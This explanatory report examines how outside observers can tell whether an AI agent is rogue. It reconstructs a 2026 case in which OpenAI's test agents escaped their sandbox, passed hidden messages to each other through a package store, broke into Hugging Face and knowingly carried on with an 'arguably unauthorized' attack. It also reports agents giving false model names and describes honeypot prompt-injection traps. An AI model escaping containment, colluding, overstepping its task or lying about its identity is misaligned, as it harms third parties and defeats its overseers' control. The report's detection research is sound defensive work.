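# Checking from outside whether an AI agent is rogue

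## What the proposed criteria ask for and who has to check them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can take many actions in a row to complete a task. Most agents work for an owner, the person or organisation that set the agent running and is answerable for it, whether or not the owner is watching. People call an agent rogue when it operates outside the control of anyone entitled to control it, but they disagree on the details. Some mainly mean that nobody is answerable for the agent, or that nobody directs it. Others mean that it pays its own running costs, copies itself or resists removal. Others mainly mean that it pursues a goal its owner never intended.

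Somebody has to check whichever criterion is used, and the first people to encounter such an agent will often be outside observers, who can see its effects or its traffic but not its instructions, its reasoning or its owner's records. For example, a cloud company might notice an odd customer, or a security team might find an intruder that works faster than any person could. The current definitions seem mostly to have been written for someone with more access.

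### The definitions in use

Policy papers tend to avoid the word "rogue" and write "loss of control" instead. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) quote a policy practitioner who calls that term "poorly defined to date". They note that it can refer to anything from a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails to a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and acquires resources across the world.

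METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, gives one of the plainer definitions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It defines a rogue deployment as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Read ordinarily, this requires both knowledge and permission to be missing, so an agent that one engineer knows about but nobody approved would not count. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unusual access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI in-house. From this METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. Without that access, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that no human knew about a deployment.

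*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The agent must therefore have broken constraints that someone set, and its operator must be unable to regain control, so an agent that misbehaves does not qualify if its operator can still stop it.

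A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 sets a much lower bar. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, loss-of-control scenarios include cases where an AI system acts against human instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals its designers did not intend. Read literally, this definition covers a coding assistant that edits a file its user told it to leave alone.

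The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international survey of research on AI risks, is at the other extreme. It reserves the term for scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording for emergency planning because it excludes everything short of a catastrophe. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The newest definition is in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a brief on the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published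 in September. It covers situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The survey, the European code and the UN panel all describe an inability, which is hard to observe. A cloud company can report that it tried to switch an agent off and failed, but not that everybody else would fail too. Until somebody tries, there is nothing to report. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that loss of control is fully observable only afterwards, when nobody can reliably contain the system any more.

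They propose testing models in advance, using 29 tasks to score each model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion, then multiplying the three scores. Across 13 models, the product correlated at 0.84 with how often the models pursued a harmful objective in simulations and got it past a monitor. The score is useful to a company choosing which model to deploy, but less useful to a cloud company looking at an unknown program on one of its servers. The cloud company may not know which model drives the program, and even a terrible score would describe the model's tendencies without showing what this particular agent is currently doing.

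Another definition, used by security practitioners, is that a rogue agent pursues goals that conflict with what its developer or operator intended, and is capable enough to act on them. The technical word for the first half is "misaligned", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines more broadly. It counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An agent that sends fraudulent invoices because its owner told it to is acting against society's intentions but not its owner's. If the owner's intentions are the standard, this agent is obedient, and an outsider who sees only the invoices can't tell whether it is obeying its owner or has gone rogue.

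### Seven questions

Taken apart, these definitions come down to seven plain questions, which fall roughly into the order in which an investigator could take them up:

1. Is it an AI agent acting without a person steering it?
2. Where does it run?
3. Who pays for it?
4. Does anyone answer for it?
5. Did that owner authorise the conduct?
6. Does it copy itself or resist removal?
7. What is it trying to do?

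None of the definitions above mentions the machine the agent runs on or the money that pays for it, but both belong on the list because other criteria depend on them. Whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" depends heavily on where the agent runs, since a hundred copies on machines that nobody has located are much harder to switch off than one rented server. The bill is often the only way to trace the server back to a person. It is also relevant to the popular idea that a rogue agent is one that pays its own way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list unauthorised resource acquisition among their seven warning signs, with examples such as gaining elevated permissions or recruiting people to help. An agent that earns money and spends it on servers may not meet that description, because its owner may have set it up to do exactly that.

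Agents that have an owner act without the owner's approval more often than the definitions suggest. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete the production environment and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. Nobody doubted whose agent it was, but whether the episode counts as rogue depends on whether anyone had authorised that step. It probably does under the Senate bill's wording, but not under the survey's, because people had the service back within a day.

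The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats autonomous replication, an AI's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself, as one of the capabilities that could make loss of control possible, and the European code names self-replication as one possible source of the risk. Neither definition makes copying sufficient by itself, which seems right because administrators routinely start extra copies of a program when the workload grows.

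### Who is looking

Four kinds of observer are likely to face these questions, and each normally sees a different slice.

The cloud provider, or host, is the company whose machines run the agent's software. It knows the account, the payment method and when somebody logged in to the control panel, and it can meter processor use, storage and traffic. It does not normally look inside the machines it rents out. Software with privileged access to a machine can capture every file access and program launch by monitoring the core of the operating system. Bollinger and colleagues describe such records as tamper-resistant even when an agent tries to modify its own logs.

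A network operator carries the traffic in between and can see when and how often a server looks up and connects to a known AI company's address, but encryption hides the content. The contact itself proves little, because thousands of ordinary developers' programs connect to the same addresses all day. Bollinger and colleagues concede that a pattern stands out only when its scale or timing is unusual.

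Another possible checker is the model provider, the company that runs the AI model and answers the agent's requests to it. Every step of an agent's reasoning needs inference, which means running the trained model to produce output. When a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs the model, it receives a request for each step. It may therefore hold much of the transcript, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, so it is only partly an outsider. But its information can also be incomplete. Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs entirely, and an account under a pseudonym may not be traceable to a person.

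Incident responders work on behalf of whoever the agent has affected, after something has gone wrong. They have the victim's logs and whatever the agent left behind, such as files, commands and new accounts. From these they can often reconstruct in detail what happened on the victim's systems, but they have little record of what happened before the agent arrived there or on whose orders it acted.

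Half of these observers can be absent. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so an agent built on one needs no model provider, and if the owner runs it at home, there is no host either. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves almost no external traces. They add that a report from someone affected by its actions may then be the only outside sign that anything happened.

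### Open, semi-open and closed records

*Signals in the Noise* also sorts evidence by how hard it is to get. Open traces are available to anyone with standard tools, such as code that an agent has published or entries in a public database of AI incidents. Semi-open traces are visible only to those who run a platform or part of the network. Closed traces require internal access, legal process or physical presence at the machine. The most informative records, including the agent's step-by-step logs, are almost all closed.

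These levels describe how hard it is for a member of the public to get the evidence. Each of the four observers already has some closed records. The host, for example, can easily open a billing file that a journalist could get only through a court. But the records are split between companies. The host has the payment details, the model provider may have the agent's reasoning, the responder has records of the damage, and nobody is obliged to put them together. One practitioner whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share safety data voluntarily, and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

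Much of the writing on detecting rogue agents from outside goes back to this one study. Five researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce produced it over twelve weeks, alongside other work, and published it on 23 June 2026. They reviewed literature from four fields (open-source investigation, cyber threat intelligence, AI safety and technology governance) and held 14 semi-structured interviews with practitioners, under a rule that keeps the speakers anonymous. The chapter on infrastructure, which is the source of the three access levels, draws on only four of those interviews. The researchers had no confirmed case of loss of control to validate their work against, and they call their frameworks exploratory.

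A "high" detection value in the study reflects the judgement of informed people rather than a measured success rate, and nobody knows how many false alarms the method would raise. The study's boldest claim is that watching traffic to the big model providers is the single most reliable way to detect an uncontrolled agent, but that ranking comes from one interviewee, a cybersecurity director. Another interviewee, a software engineer who builds AI products, thought it was futile to look for technical differences between agents and humans at all, and both may be right about the systems they know.

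The study also excludes malicious use, on the grounds that the threat actor in those cases is human and the AI is only a tool. That is a sensible way to limit a twelve-week project, but an investigator can't exclude those cases in advance, because part of the job is finding out whether a human is behind the agent.

### The two-situations test

To find out whether an observer can check a criterion, we can imagine two situations that are identical except that the agent meets the criterion in only one of them. If the records the observer normally holds would look the same in both, the observer cannot settle the criterion, and collecting more of those records will not help. Any difference in the records is the evidence to look for. Many differences appear only some of the time, and then the weight of the finding depends on its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable it is if the criterion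 is met than if it is not) and on how common agents that meet the criterion are.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend a similar exercise from intelligence work, where analysts train themselves to ask what other explanations the same evidence would support. The version here is cruder, but a tired engineer can do it in two minutes.

Suppose the criterion to check is whether anyone answers for an agent. A woman rents a small server and runs an agent on it that watches prices in a few online shops, buys goods when they are cheap and relists them at a markup. The agent reasons by sending requests to a commercial model provider through her account, and her bank card pays for both the server and the model automatically. She checks on it about once a week. Consider two situations at three in the morning. In the first, she is asleep. In the second, she died the evening before, and nobody else knows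 that the agent exists.

The host, the network operator, the model provider and an incident responder could pool everything they have that night and still not know whether the agent has an owner. In either case, the host sees a paid-up account, a modest processor load and no login since Sunday, and the network operator sees the same traffic. The model provider has the best view, possibly including every line of the agent's reasoning, but the transcript is also the same in both cases because her last instruction was days old when she went to bed. If the agent has by now annoyed one of the shops enough for it to call in an incident responder, the responder finds the same purchases in the logs either way.

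Waiting helps somewhat, because the weekly visits stop and her card eventually expires. A living owner would probably replace the card. But living owners also go into hospital, change banks and lose interest in their projects, so three weeks of silence makes death or abandonment more likely without establishing it. The payments are even worse evidence than the silence. Her card may go on paying for months, until the bank learns of her death, and until then the paid bill would reassure anyone who took it for a sign of an owner. The paid bill is a poor proxy for a living owner, where a proxy is a visible property used as evidence for one that cannot be seen.

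The host does not have to wait, though. It can write to the owner and demand a reply within a week. She could reply if she had only been asleep, but not if she were dead. However, the agent has access to her mailbox for its order confirmations, so it could reply for her, and the host could not tell the difference by e-mail. The host would need to reach her through a channel that the agent cannot use.

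Other criteria, such as whether the agent is copying itself, are easier for the host to check on the same server. If the agent opened a second server under her account one night, the host would notice the new machine in its records at once. But those records, again, would not show whether she had told the agent to expand.

Suppose, finally, that the host learns that she is dead. The agent is rogue if the criterion is that nobody answers for it. It is not rogue by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition, because it has never strayed from its authorised constraints and its goals are exactly the ones she gave it. It is not rogue by METR's definition either, which requires both human knowledge and human permission to be missing. No living human knows about the agent, but a human did give permission. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also excludes it, because the host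 can regain control at any time by switching off the server.

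## A real case seen from outside: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The price-watching agent and its dead owner are invented, but in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to investigate real AI agents without knowing who owned them. The owner turned out to be OpenAI. Both companies published detailed accounts within six weeks of the first announcement, so we can compare what each could establish at each date with what was true.

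### What Hugging Face could establish alone

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had caught an intruder earlier that week in part of its production systems, the machines that run its live service. The intruder had come in through the software that processes datasets and had spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. It had reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to log in. Hugging Face described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

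Hugging Face's evidence was a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, too many for people to read quickly, so the company used AI to analyze it. It first submitted the material to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't tell whether an attacker or an investigator had submitted the commands, because the text is the same either way. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Within hours, the company's AI agents had produced a timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys.

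Hugging Face had a firm answer to one of the seven questions an investigator would want to answer. It was sure, correctly, that it was dealing with AI agents that no person was steering. It could also trace the attack to a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computers) and a control channel that moved between public services, but these were only the equipment nearest to its own systems. It could not tell who was paying for the agents, who was responsible for them or whether anyone had authorised the attack.

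Hugging Face also did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one", meaning a commercial model that somebody had talked out of its safety rules or a downloaded model that had none. Both possibilities assume that somebody wanted the attack to happen. Neither was correct. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the attack came from its own models, which it had been testing in-house with their safeguards deliberately reduced to find out how well they could hack.

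That was a reasonable assumption, and Hugging Face had acted on it by reporting the intrusion to law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still treated the breach as a step from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, which he thought would have caused an international crisis. On 16 July, Hugging Face had no published evidence that ruled this out.

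One detail did point away from ordinary crime. According to Hugging Face's later, fuller account, the only customer content the intruder read was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI models can hack. A thief looking for something to sell would be unlikely to stop at those, but an agent taking such a test would have an obvious use for them. This makes it much more likely that the intruder was an agent that had escaped from a test. It does little to identify whose test it was, because many companies and researchers could be running one. Hugging Face may not have noticed the pattern by 16 July, since it was still working out whether the intruder had touched any customer data.

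### Where the log came from

Hugging Face explained on 27 July that much of the log came from somebody else's machine. Its long forensic timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, whose summary Schneier reproduces, describes how the agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base for the rest of the campaign. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from this base. It matched the actions in them to its own platform's records and used open-weight models to decipher most of what the agents had encrypted.

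This gave it about 17,600 actions from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and it grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The number of actions is close to the figure in the first announcement, so both probably come from the same log.

Much of the reconstruction depended on those recovered files. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 3,779 of the actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. By OpenAI's chronology, the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production machines early on 11 July. So more than a quarter of the reconstructed actions came before the break-in itself, and Hugging Face's own servers could have recorded few of them. Incident responders usually have no record of that earlier stage, but Hugging Face had one because the agents had left their logs on a machine it could access.

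An investigator who traced the attack back one step from Hugging Face would have reached the Modal customer, whose only mistake was leaving a program open to the internet without protection. The investigator could easily have stopped there, before reaching the source of the attack. Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its account on 29 July to clarify that the intruder had not compromised Modal's infrastructure.

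The log also covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the company wrote of "the agent" as if there had been only one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had access to transcripts held by OpenAI, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 700 agents joined the attack. Several hundred agents that share tools, stolen credentials and a base can leave much the same trail as one very busy agent.

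OpenAI contributed to the timeline of 27 July, and Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's published account for the first stage, the agents' escape from their test environment. The announcement of 16 July is therefore the better guide to what a victim can establish without help from the agents' owner.

### What the owner knew

OpenAI had far better records than Hugging Face, but for a week after the attack ended it did not know that its agents had been involved. OpenAI explains how this happened in its August technical report. It had set the agents to work on ExploitGym in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other, but the sandboxes gave them access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Since May, agents in various training and test runs had been misusing this store to leave one another messages and to get online indirectly.

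People at OpenAI had seen parts of this. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents that were scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the security holes they knew about.

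Testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI now concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after the public announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data.

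This means that asking companies may not settle who owns an agent, because an owner that has not noticed what its agents are doing gives the same answer as a company that has nothing to do with them. If Hugging Face had asked every large AI company that day whether the agents were theirs, OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it knew of no connection. In the case of the price-watching agent, the host only had to reach the owner through a channel that the agent could not use. That works when the only doubt is whether there is a living owner to reach.

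The date of this first contact is uncertain. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which four people, including Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, said that the two companies did not communicate until 20 July. OpenAI's later report dates the customer enquiry to 17 July. Both accounts could be right if the enquiry was routine and never reached the people handling the intrusion.

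Two days after the enquiry, shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory logins. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. At that point nothing suggested a connection with Hugging Face, and the activity that set off the alert had played no part in the break-in there. The intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research network. If they had done nothing conspicuous after 13 July, it is hard to say when OpenAI would have started looking.

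OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company already knew what to look for when it introduced this monitoring.

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, was less clear on all this than the August report. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate about the alert of 19 July, but a reader could easily have concluded that the company caught its agents while the intrusion was under way. Reuters soon reported that OpenAI did not notice the hacking spree until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had heard about it (quoted in Paganini, 2026). Outsiders should treat an owner's first account with caution, because the owner has the most to lose.

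### How the two investigations met

Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or system is behind an observed action. Here it came about almost by accident, on 20 July.

While following up the alert, OpenAI's security team examined an account at a third company, which the August report calls only "Organization 1". The agents had been storing files in the account, which belonged to a user whose login details had leaked onto the internet. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this out as his favourite detail because this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the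 hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1.

None of the three matches proves much by itself:

- **The credentials.** Some of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents used had been lying about on the public internet, where a second thief could have found them too. OpenAI itself writes only that the match made it "possible" that both companies were investigating the same incident.
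- **The hostname.** OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so traces of its servers might appear in Hugging Face's records for innocent reasons. Even among the intruder's traces, the name could have meant that somebody had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there, just as the agents were attacking from the Modal customer's machine.
- **The shared account.** Its login details had leaked, so anyone who had found them could have been using it.

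Together, these clues are hard to explain away. A rival explanation would need another intruder with the same stolen credentials, the same borrowed account and some link to the same OpenAI server, all within a few days. OpenAI could then check its agents' transcripts for evidence of the intrusion.

Neither company could have done this alone. The hostname and the account were in Hugging Face's files, but only OpenAI could confirm that its agents had been using them. OpenAI could see that its agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, but it needed Hugging Face to tell it that an intruder had taken the same ones.

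The first public accounts reflected this division, with each company describing the part of the attack it could see best. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out on 21 July that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The August report shows that these were parts of the same attack, in which the agents used leaked credentials to get their dataset onto the platform.

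Hugging Face might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI without the message of 20 July. It had the hostname, and it had gone to the police, who can demand records that a victim cannot. But that would probably have taken longer, and it would still have ended with a request for OpenAI's files. If a hobbyist had instead started similar agents with an open-weight model on a rented server and then stopped paying attention, Hugging Face's log might have looked much the same, but the operator would have had no security team to notice the stolen credentials and contact Hugging Face.

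Knowing whose agents they were also made it possible to look for earlier activity. *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA in September, said that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI's August report describes activity of this kind on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated research run used six exposed user credentials. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July does not mention it. Agents that log in with a real user's credentials can easily pass for that user, at least until somebody has a reason to check.

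Any responder now has to consider that an intrusion may be an escaped test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether the agents had "gone rogue"

By 22 July the main facts were public. OpenAI had given its models a hacking test, and while working on it they had broken into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, two experts disagreed about what to call the incident.

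Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said. He thought the agent had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, without implying that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He also disputed that the agent had merely done as it was told, because he thought breaking into somebody else's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to do the job.

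Woodward and Hobbhahn hardly disagree about what happened. Woodward asks whether the agent was still working on the job it had been given, and Hobbhahn asks whether it was doing the job in a way its owner would accept. An agent can pass Woodward's test using almost any method, just as a builder who steals bricks for a wall he was hired to build is still doing what he was asked. Hobbhahn's test handles the builder better, but somebody has to decide how far outside the owner's intentions an agent must go to count as rogue. The coding agent that deleted a production environment at Amazon might also count, though many people would call that just a bad mistake.

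Both men were speaking a day after OpenAI's first statement, and the later reports support Hobbhahn somewhat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes recorded reasoning in which an agent describes the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carries on with its goal in mind. Woodward could accept this without changing his answer, because an agent that knowingly cheats on a test is still trying to pass it. He would have more trouble with OpenAI's finding that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were working for the group.

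Use of the word "rogue" also remained inconsistent. On the same day as the interviews, Scientific American ran another article, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, although OpenAI's statement does not contain the word. After the forensic timeline came out, Dubach still argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI". In September, Reuters was still writing of "rogue AI agents".

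The formal definitions divide over the case in the same way. The case clearly counts under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, since the agents operated beyond their intended scope. It does not count under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control without extreme cost, although the company did not find and shut down the last version from the same family of models until 29 July. METR's definition depends on human knowledge and permission. OpenAI's staff had started the agents and knew they were running, but neither knew about the attack nor permitted it, so the answer depends on whether the definition is about running the agents or about what the agents did.

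The definition by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the hardest to apply. It requires an operator who can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes. OpenAI could have stopped the test runs at any time between 11 and 13 July, but it did not know it had a reason to.

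## Telling an AI agent from a person or an ordinary script

Hugging Face concluded from its logs that AI agents had carried out the July intrusion and that no person was steering them. It was right about both, but each claim needs its own evidence. When a hacker approves each command a chatbot suggests, a language model is involved but a person is steering it. A scheduled backup script runs with no one steering it and no language model involved. Most of the available tests help determine whether a language model is choosing the actions, so this section starts with that question.

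### Pace and working hours

Speed is the easiest sign to measure, because anyone with a server's logs can time the gap between the server's output and the visitor's next command. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) timed their own hacking agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Human testers needed several seconds to read, think and type. But most of the bots that attacked the researchers' servers also replied in under 1.7 seconds, and nearly all of those were presumably ordinary scripts. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the visitor isn't a person typing, but it is almost no help in distinguishing a language model from a script. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a model that reasons at length before each command can take as long as a person.

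Working hours have the same weakness. Bollinger and colleagues describe an account that contributed code to GitHub in a 56-hour burst. One person could hardly do that, but a scheduled program could, and so could several people sharing a login.

All three experts interviewed about behaviour doubted that timing was a reliable sign, though it may still catch a careless agent. One pointed out that attackers have randomised the delays in their tools for years, because perfectly even timing used to give them away. Another expected a rogue agent to keep office hours and go quiet overnight. The third thought there might be nothing to disguise, since an agent with no deadline could work through a large task in ordinary steps at an ordinary pace.

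### Planted text

Reworr and Volkov set up honeypots, decoy servers that are deliberately easy to break into, to separate agents from scripts. They hid messages to language models in the login banner, in the output of common commands and in files. One message told any language model reading it to enter the meaningless command "cat8193" before continuing its task. A script would ignore this. A curious person might type the command, but not within two seconds, so the researchers counted an agent as confirmed only if it both followed the hidden instructions and replied that quickly.

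In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. One visitor followed the planted text with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed it but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers suspected a person who had played along. When real cases are this rare, even a very good test can mislead. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in a million would have produced about eight false alarms.

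Planted text has since become less useful. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, found it unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5. A capable agent can also tell from the text at once that it is in a trap. A visitor that quickly obeys the text is still probably a language model, but one that ignores it could be an agent, a person or an ordinary script.

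### Obstacles that require reading

Pasquini and colleagues replaced the hidden instructions with decoy services that require an agent to do something that reveals it is an agent before it gets access. One imitates a server that holds keys and passwords for electrical substations. A visitor has to name the AI model it runs on before the server opens a session, then write several short documents, including a risk assessment, before the server releases the keys.

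A decoy like this also tests how a visitor adapts to unexpected errors. In one run, an agent using the model Mistral Medium 3.5 first sent an empty request, and the server returned an error listing the missing fields. Two seconds later the agent sent a complete request that included its model's real name. A script can repeat a failed request or give up, but it can't fill in a field its programmer didn't know about. A person could, but would be unlikely to do it in two seconds.

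Adapting quickly to an obstacle is much stronger evidence of a language model than speed or adaptation alone, provided that the obstacle is new. Programmers anticipate common errors, so a script that recovers from one may only be following a rule written in advance. Whoever runs the server can create a new obstacle, but an incident responder working from old logs can look for this evidence only if the intruder happened to run into one.

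Pasquini and colleagues tested their decoys only on AI agents, so their results don't show how often people or scripts would trigger false alarms. They instead measured how often they could tell which of 15 models was driving an agent. They relied on the declared name if it was plausible and on writing style otherwise, and were right in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

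Most of that accuracy comes from the declared names, although agents often gave false ones. In 32% of runs, an agent gave at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried 69 different strings. The researchers achieved good accuracy by discarding names on a list of commonly borrowed ones and taking the first plausible name that remained.

An agent's declared name becomes unreliable when its owner tells it to lie. In a test with six models, instructions to give a false name cut the accuracy of declared names from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%, but the style classifier had been trained on samples of every model doing that task with the same supporting software. In the main experiment, when the classifier had not been trained on either the task or the type of supporting software, style alone identified the right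 model in only 36% to 54% of runs.

The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands, also leaves traces. Some harnesses shorten any password they recognise before the model sees it. If a decoy password comes back with its middle replaced by dots, it has probably passed through a harness of that kind, because a script would have copied the whole password. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for an answer, which a decoy can measure by not replying. Tests like these identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs.

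An unprompted claim to be an AI agent is much weaker evidence than any of this. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a message whose sender claims to be "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". The claim may be true, but a person could have typed it in a few seconds.

### Browser and traffic fingerprints

Website operators can examine the software that a visitor uses. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues sent six AI web agents to decoy sites with various bot defences and recorded details of each visitor's network connection, page requests and browser. Some agents got past every defence, but the recorded details distinguished all six from human visitors and from one another. Tools meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot.

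In a similar experiment in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a classifier told six agent systems, people and traditional web crawlers apart with 100% accuracy when it had data from complete visits to a test site. After only three page requests, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is at best 100%, was just over 60%.

These results cast doubt on the view of a software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed. He thought such comparisons futile because an agent on someone's own computer uses the same hardware, browser and connection as its owner. He may still be right about agents that nobody has catalogued. The fingerprints belong to particular products, and another interviewee noted that agents increasingly write their own tools for each job, which leaves no shared signature to look up. A conventional program that controls a browser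 the same way may also have much the same fingerprint as an agent.

A network operator can also see the size and timing of each encrypted packet. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used these to identify which of 50 known agents a person was using, with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a later benchmark result of 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for each model) in recognising the underlying model.

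Zhang and colleagues recorded the traffic between a user and an agent. An agent working alone may produce very little traffic of this kind, since it connects mainly to its model provider and to whatever it is working on, so the same accuracy may not carry over.

Outsiders can sometimes find agents in public records. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the records of a security service that scans web addresses. They found about 30,000 scans from between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents using the service to get round limits on their internet access. They sorted the evidence into higher and moderate confidence, and linked some of the activity to agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. That link makes their case much stronger than odd-looking scans alone would.

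### Too much work or too much skill

The three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed about behaviour rated output patterns as the most reliable sign of an AI agent. One pattern is doing far more than the task needs. A human attacker disguising code might scramble one function and rename a few variables, whereas an agent might scramble the entire codebase because the extra work takes it so little effort. The other pattern is using great skill for a trivial aim, such as attacking a barely defended target with the sophistication of a national intelligence service. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably fits this second pattern, because the agents read so little customer content after breaking in.

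Incident responders are best placed to look for these patterns because they can see both the methods and the damage. But to judge whether an intruder did more than its task required, they need to know the task, and they usually have to guess it from the same actions. The patterns can also have ordinary explanations. Off-the-shelf tools can scramble a whole codebase with one command, and a trainee may choose an easy target to practise an advanced technique.

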